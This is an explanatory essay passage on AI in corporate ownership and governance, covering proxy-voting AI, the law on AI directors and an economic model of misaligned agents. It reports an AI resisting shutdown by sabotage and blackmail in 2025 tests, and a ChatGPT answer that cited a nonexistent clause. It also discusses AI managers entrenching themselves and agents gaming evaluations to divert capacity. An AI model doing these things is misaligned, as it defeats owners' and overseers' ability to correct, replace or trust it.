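Owners can go wrong even when they take advice from an AI much simpler than one that runs a firm. *AI in the boardroom* (Neely, 2026) describes an Australian case in which two director-shareholders asked ChatGPT, instead of a lawyer, how to remove a third. Its advice treated him as an underperforming employee and cited a clause that did not exist in the company's constitution. The court found that the two directors had acted oppressively towards him.

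### Letting AI decide how to vote

Asset managers have begun to use AI to help decide how to vote the shares they manage, which is one of the main tasks of ownership. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm, which manages over 7 trillion dollars, stopped using the voting advisers ISS and Glass Lewis. Fortune (2026) describes it as the first major manager to rely solely on its own AI-driven platform, Proxy IQ. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) explains that the platform analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and recommends votes to JPMorgan's fund managers. JPMorgan has therefore delegated the research and the first recommendation to AI, but its managers can still disagree.

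It is unclear how often managers will disagree with an AI's voting recommendations. In a speech published as the SEC's *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, the head of the agency's investment management division noted that many firms had let a voting adviser's recommendations become their default, and that overriding a default takes effort. He also promoted AI agents that could read hundreds of companies' voting papers, compare them with a manager's stated values and recommend votes almost for free. He said that managers must review the results, and that AI should support human judgement without replacing it. EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026) reports that managers remain responsible for their votes when they use an outside voting adviser. The same would almost certainly apply when they use their own software.

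Cheap AI advice could help savers more than managers, because it would remove much of the work that makes small shareholders apathetic. A saver whose fund holds 500 companies, each with ten items on its ballot, faces 5,000 decisions a year, which would take her over 800 hours at ten minutes each. With an AI agent, she could state her priorities once and spend an hour checking a sample of its decisions. If funds let savers vote, the agents of millions of them could together change results.

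In September 2026, SEC staff cleared a Tesla plan that lets individual shareholders give a standing instruction to vote as the board recommends at every meeting. Other companies may copy it, according to *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (Hunter, 2026). About 30 per cent of individual investors vote, compared with 77 per cent of institutions. The plan doesn't need AI, but it shows how a default can favour managers.

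Suppose individuals own 30 of a company's 100 shares, about the proportion at Goldman Sachs, which has its own version of the plan. At those rates, individuals cast 9 votes and institutions cast 54. Suppose also that a proposal the board opposes wins 55 per cent, or about 35 of the 63 votes. If half of the individuals' 21 unused votes were automatically cast with the board, those 35 votes would be only 47 per cent of the total, and the proposal would fail.

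The shareholder advocate James McRitchie wanted investors to be able to set voting instructions based on their own priorities, such as climate protection. SEC staff said in October that companies need not offer alternatives to following the board's recommendations. But a programme may, under certain conditions, let shareholders follow a third party's recommendations instead. An AI adviser that savers chose themselves might qualify, if a company agreed to include it.

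### Replacing the managers

An AI manager cannot refuse to leave because of pride or a large severance package. But a company that has used one for years might find it hard to operate without it. Suppose replacing the system would interrupt business and cost the owners 50 million dollars, and they discount future money at 10 per cent a year. They gain from replacing it only if

*yearly loss to the manager > cost of replacement × discount rate*

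Owners gain by replacing the AI manager only if it diverts more than 5 million dollars a year. Owners who know about a smaller loss would do better to tolerate it, even though they have the legal right to act. An AI manager that made itself harder to replace could divert more before owners would gain by replacing it.

AI could also make replacement cheaper. A new chief executive may need a year to learn the business, while a new AI system could read the company's entire records in days. If replacement cost 5 million dollars, owners would act on any loss above 500,000 dollars a year. The company could help by keeping its records in a form that a rival developer's system could use.

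An AI system running a firm might resist being replaced. Hadfield and Koh cite tests from 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut it down, and a Claude model tended to blackmail people who it believed were trying to shut it down. The tests did not involve dismissing a company's management, but they show that owners cannot assume an AI manager will accept dismissal just because it has no career to protect.

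In law, people still make the final decisions, although Fasken's *AI in the Boardroom E5* (2026) describes Delaware as taking steps towards an "AI corporation". Heminway (2026), in a favourable review titled *Bots as Corporate Directors?*, reports the legal scholar Zhaoyi Li's argument that an AI agent could effectively fill a decision-making role like a director's.

Courts have so far treated AI as a tool whose users remain responsible. In a case about the board of the casino company Star Entertainment, Australia's Federal Court accepted that directors commonly use AI to get through their papers. It objected to directors relying on summaries privately without an agreed policy, and said that technology could help them understand but could not replace their judgement. Neely notes that the court did not hold a board liable for using a summary tool. *AI in the boardroom* (Davison, 2026), from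 a South African legal consultancy, goes further and says that directors who adopt an AI system's output as their own decision risk losing the protection courts normally give honest business judgements.

These rules give owners somebody to sue and a human board to elect, but they do not ensure that the board understands the company. Jørgensen reports that 49 per cent of directors are reviewing which board decisions should remain human-led, while nearly half of public companies have not formally enabled AI use in board work.

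Liability may also weaken as AI systems receive broader instructions. Hadfield and Koh point out that the law seldom holds people liable for harm they could not foresee or avoid. Directors can foresee most of what might go wrong when they tell an AI agent to negotiate one contract, but not when they tell it to make a million dollars.

### Whether market prices can discipline an AI manager

Owners who cannot supervise an AI manager might hope that market forces will keep it in line. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, uses a mathematical model to examine whether they would. He assumes that people own every firm and receive all wages and profits, so the income link is complete.

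Each owner gives an AI agent some computing capacity. The agent divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem that the evaluation was meant to test. The owner knows what the agent values but cannot enforce how it uses the capacity. The agent maximises

*(share of profit that people expect to keep × profit) + score on the unauthorised task*

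People may not keep all the profit, because diversion across the economy raises the chance of a disaster that destroys part of the economy's output. One agent's actions can harm other firms; Pinter's example is the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. In the model, a disaster reduces profits but does not change the agents' scores.

Prices restrain the agents from diverting capacity. When agents divert more, firms have less useful AI work to combine with human labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agent more reason to stop diverting because it cares partly about profit. But diversion also makes a disaster more likely, so people expect to keep less of the profit, and useful work becomes less attractive to the agent than the unauthorised task.

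If the second effect is strong enough, the same economy can settle in two very different states. Pinter illustrates this with a disaster that destroys 99 per cent of output. The results below, from his equations, show output relative to an economy without diversion.

| | Low diversion | High diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity that agents divert | 3% | 87% |
| Output before any disaster | 99% | 67% |
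| Chance of a disaster | 14% | 99% |
| Average output left for people | 86% | 1.5% |

The two columns have the same owners, technology and agent goals, and differ only in expectations. If each agent expects the others to divert little, profits look safe and useful work is worth doing, but if it expects heavy diversion, it sees little profit left to protect. A third solution lies between the two, at 35 per cent, but small errors in expectations would push the economy away from it.

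Pinter chose those numbers to illustrate the possibility. When he asked leading AI models to suggest plausible values, their central answers produced only one outcome, with fairly low diversion. This is weak evidence because he was asking AI systems how far AI systems would misbehave. He treats the exercise as exploratory. The restraint from wages would also disappear if firms stopped hiring people, although in a two-industry version of his model, the prices of goods can provide some of the same restraint.

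An owner could pay for *verification*, checks that reduce the agent's incentive to divert capacity. If every firm did this, useful production would rise and push up wages, which would undo part of the benefit. Pinter finds that people can gain if all firms together move a little money from AI capacity into verification. A single owner has too little reason to move the money because everyone else gets most of the reduction in risk. A universal owner would have more reason, but it would need enough votes to make each company comply.

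Pinter keeps the agents' goals fixed. Hadfield and Koh describe a harsher model by Ely and Szentes, in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some machines copy themselves too readily, and market prices fail to stop them from spreading because buyers cannot reliably tell them apart from the rest. Eventually the economy produces only machines, and human consumption falls to zero.

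### Property, the state and the loss of wages

If a board dismisses an AI manager and the people operating the system refuse to switch it off, the owners need a court order and a state willing to enforce it. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents lack the registration that lets courts identify people and companies. They suggest tying each agent that signs contracts to an accountable person or company. That would also help owners find out which system to stop. They also discuss the alternative of legal personhood, which would let people sue an AI agent directly. The agent would need its own assets for a court to seize, and those assets would no longer belong to shareholders.

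Small shareholders rarely find it worth suing a large company. AI lawyers could make legal action affordable for them, but the company could use AI lawyers too, and would probably have more money to spend on them.

Some critics doubt that courts would matter at all. They argue that property rests on force, and that a vastly more capable AI would have no more reason to respect a share register than people have to respect the territories dogs mark. They also question whether a chief executive whose AI obeyed only him would step down just because the board had the legal right to dismiss him.

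Scott Alexander, who wrote *Ascended Economy?*, has argued that property could survive. He thinks AI systems might follow a published specification that requires them to obey the law and sometimes defer to a corporate board. He also argues that the people in charge would be rich and have good reasons to preserve the existing order, and that there would be little time to replace it. One reply was that ordinary shareholders cannot directly influence the specification. Shareholders could then keep their property while the small group that writes the specification makes the decisions.

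Another defence comes from evolutionary game theory. Animals that let whoever arrived first keep a territory avoid harmful fights, and can do better than animals that always fight or always give way. AI systems might likewise need property rules among themselves, and hesitate to rob people because that would weaken the rules. But they could also respect only each other's property, or persuade people to sign their property away legally.

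Kulveit's own, less dramatic concern is that living on capital would make people more dependent on the state than they already are. Davidson accepts this for people who need payments from taxes, but expects many others to own capital and not need them.

Duvenaud, answering on Kulveit's behalf, pointed to how much income a person has left when the state stops enforcing shareholders' rights. If two people each receive 50,000 dollars a year, one with 45,000 from wages and 5,000 from shares and the other with everything from shares, the first would lose 10 per cent of her income and the second would lose all of it. Davidson is right that both depend on the state for their shares, but the second person has far more at stake, as Duvenaud says, and no job to fall back on.

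The state might also have less reason to protect her. Davidson agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that governments lose an incentive to look after citizens once they no longer need citizens' labour. A government that relied on a few very large shareholders for revenue would have much more reason to protect their property than to protect a pension account worth 12,600 dollars.

Retired people already live without wages, and most democracies protect their pensions fairly well. But retired people vote in large numbers, and they have allies among workers who pay taxes, can strike and expect to draw pensions themselves. If AI did all the work, everyone would depend on property or state payments as pensioners do now, and nobody could threaten to strike if the government stopped protecting them.
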